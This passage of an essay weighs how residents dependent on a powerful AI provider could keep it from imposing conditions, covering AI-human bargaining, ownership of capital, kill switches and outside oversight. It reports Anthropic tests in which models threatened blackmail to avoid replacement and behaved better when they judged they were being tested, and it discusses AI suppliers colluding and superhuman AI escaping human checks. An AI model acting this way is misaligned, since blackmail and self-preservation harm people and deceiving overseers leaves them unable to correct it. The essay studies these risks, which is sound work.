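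Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their makers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they think a weak AI can't bind the much smarter system it becomes, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. Companies have a similar problem, since a new owner could buy the provider and decide not to keep its promise.

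Their argument is strongest when no one can control the AI any longer and keeping the promise requires it to give something up. An unconditional floor could take very little to provide, as the earlier figure of 0.1 a week per resident suggests. They expect a superintelligence to begrudge even small amounts, which is plausible if it wants as much of something as it can get. An AI with modest aims might keep the promise because breaking it was not worth the effort.

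### Promises that pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about bargains. They agree that AI systems may well have goals people dislike, and that each side would then have reason to strike first. They also agree that a grand peace treaty would not help, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it.

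Their remedy is a long series of small trades. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, so that an AI could, for example, trade a cure for a cancer for computing power. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. Both sides then expect to gain more from thousands of further trades than from a war, and an AI that owns property also has something a court can take away.

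Both sides also benefit from peace because fighting is wasteful. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both. The room for agreement shrinks as the AI gets stronger. If it would win 95% of the time and the war would destroy only 5% of resources, it could expect about 90% from fighting and would give up less than 10% to keep the peace. If it were certain to win and nothing would be destroyed, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

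Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They write that no cooperation of this kind is possible with an arbitrarily powerful AI, though they think it would have to be very powerful. They also describe a danger that depends less on the AI's strength. An AI short of computer chips may be willing to hire people, who don't need advanced chips to live, but one short of energy competes with people for something they need, and might do better to take the power supply and let them starve.

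Salib and Goldstein's model supports a wage better than it supports a floor, because a floor must also cover people with nothing to trade, such as babies. Technicians who maintain the provider's machines have their work to trade each week, and they could bargain for everyone. If their contract required a delivery to every address, and they stopped work whenever a household was left out, the promise would become a series of small bargains of the kind Salib and Goldstein trust, for as long as the provider needed technicians.

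An arrangement like this can weaken when money runs short, so a promise made in good years may be a poor guide to what happens later. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) notes that after oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments in the Gulf states cut subsidies on necessities and frequently responded with repression when people objected.

### Do current models use threats?

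In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails said that the new model would share its values.

In June 2025, Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* extended the idea to sixteen models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to behave this way made blackmail much rarer but did not stop it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so these rates are little guide to everyday use. But they show that a system with no human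 upbringing can make a conditional threat when its position is at risk.

Anthropic later reported that the Claude models it had released since October 2025 never used blackmail in this test, which suggests that training can remove at least some of this behaviour. But the test was well known by then, so the newer models may have recognised it. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A provider that behaved well only under inspection would be hard to distinguish from a trustworthy one. None of these models controlled anyone's food, so the results are also weak evidence about a provider that does.

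### Taking the decision out of the provider's hands

Residents who can't rely on a promise could try to make it hard for the provider to attach conditions. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Device | What it depends on | If the provider is strong enough to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| People own productive capital | Courts that enforce ownership, or physical control of the machines | Legal titles fail; machines that owners control themselves may hold out |
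| Automatic payment by a fixed rule | No single person or system being able to edit the rule or the list | It fails, because the provider rewrites the rule |
| Several independent suppliers | Separate owners, software and supply lines | It helps if rivals are about as strong and do not collude |
| Local stocks and production | Storage, land, power and freedom to produce | It buys time, unless the provider seizes them |
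| Outside adjudication | Judges it does not feed, and someone to enforce their rulings | It fails |
| A provider whose values exclude conditions | The ability to instil such values and check them | It holds, if the values are real and stay fixed |

### Owning the machines

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces it. Capital here means things like machines, buildings and company shares.

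Philanthropy gives people no control, while a basic income gives them a little through their votes for the politicians who tax companies. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's say and lets it collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" gives citizens shares directly. In the most extreme option, each citizen owns actual equipment fitted with a device that lets them direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho include these "kill switches" to show how far control could go, but admit that they sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if badly designed.

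The argument for going further than basic income is historical. Industrial work brought people together in cities and made it worth teaching them to read, which also helped them organise and strike. Once robots do the work, switching off a machine could take the place of a strike. Trammell and Ho also give the counterargument that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value. Taxpayers keep the system going because each helps pay for punishing the others if they cheat.

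People could use a basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho suggest three reasons why the state might buy them on people's behalf: some people would save too little, widespread ownership protects everyone from concentrated power, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. The state might also restrict sales, because otherwise a resident could sell her shares after one bad winter and depend on the provider again.

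What people own matters as much as how much they own. A share in the provider pays out only if the provider chooses to pay or a court forces it to. A household with its own greenhouse, well and repair robot can still eat during a dispute with the provider. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that financial independence helped women leave unhappy marriages without making satisfied wives more likely to divorce. Similarly, a resident with her own greenhouse might keep taking the provider's deliveries for years, but she would be able to say no to the provider.

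Switches can be useful even if they don't always work, a point Salib and Goldstein make about a way of shutting down dangerous AI. Suppose the provider would gain 1 from cutting off its critics and lose 50 if the residents' machines were shut down. It then has nothing to gain from cutting off critics if the switches have more than a 2% chance of working. But if the machines belong to the delivery system, using the switches would also stop the neighbours' food, so it is safer to put the switches on equipment that the provider needs and the town can do without.

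### Rules, rivals and reserves

A fixed rule would send money or goods to every address without the provider deciding anything, roughly as the Alaska dividend does. Who writes the rule matters. Simpson borrows an example from Pettit in which a drinker gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. A friend who refuses to return the key tonight is following the drinker's instructions, but he would be dominating the drinker if he had made up the same rule himself for the drinker's own good. So a delivery rule that residents wrote and can change protects them from domination much better than an identical rule that the provider adopted out of kindness.

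Someone must still be able to correct the list when people move or die. The town could require three officials, chosen by different groups, to approve each removal, and keep the old entry if they disagree. This would protect residents from one corrupt official or a faulty program, but not from a provider that controlled the vans and sent them somewhere else.

Having several suppliers would help only if one could fail without the others. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of demanding obedience in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do so in the same year is 0.1%. If all three run the same AI model, a shared fault could raise that chance to nearly 10%. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* suggests that several powerful AI systems with different goals might check one another, and describes this as one of the more promising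 remedies.

The three suppliers might also collude. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work from 2014 on simple programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will too, and two such programs cooperate even without outside enforcement. People can't read each other's minds this way, but advanced AI systems perhaps could. The suppliers could then keep a secret agreement to impose the same terms far more reliably than three human companies could. Simpson's three kind masters would fairly describe the town's position, and Pettit's reply to him would offer little comfort, because these masters would know they could act together.

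Local stocks are a simpler safeguard. Feeding ten thousand people on rice alone, at about 2,100 calories each a day, takes roughly 6 tonnes a day, or about 525 tonnes for three months. A town could store that much. Water is harder, since even a bare 15 litres per person a day comes to 13.5 million litres over three months, and the town would do better with wells and its own pumps. Insulin has to stay cold and eventually expires. A stock gives residents time to find another supplier or win a dispute, but it is worth much less if the provider can outwait them. Local production lasts longer, but the ban on rival AI could make it illegal or inefficient.

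### Judges and values

An outside court could order the provider to resume deliveries. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains why ordinary oversight might fail against an AI much more capable than its overseers. Legislators can supervise a central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target, judge its governors' answers and replace those governors. If legislators could no longer follow the governors' reasoning or enforce their removal, these checks would all weaken. A formal right to override the AI would likewise be of little use if its overseers couldn't exercise it in practice.

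The paper doesn't discuss one advantage of an unconditional floor, which is that a judge can check whether the provider delivered by counting boxes. Deciding whether a condition was reasonable would require her to assess the provider's reasons, which might be beyond any human. The paper does recommend limiting a powerful AI's role to areas where people can judge it by results. Deliveries to a public list are about as easy to judge as anything it might do, though enforcing the judgment is still a separate problem.

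If nothing outside the provider can restrain it, only its own values could protect people. This fits Mohseni's result that people's welfare depends on an AI's alignment once they have no leverage left. The provider's values are also the device people are least able to check, for the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give. It therefore makes sense to build the other devices first, while the provider still needs permission, customers or technicians, and to use the time they provide to find out what it values.

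Good values in the AI would help even if a company or a state gave the orders. The AI could refuse to remove a dissident's address from the list, as a decent street organiser might once have done. But its owners could retrain it or replace it with a more obedient system, unless the law or their own technicians stopped them. So residents would want to know who is allowed to change the AI's values, and whether anyone outside the company would notice if they did.
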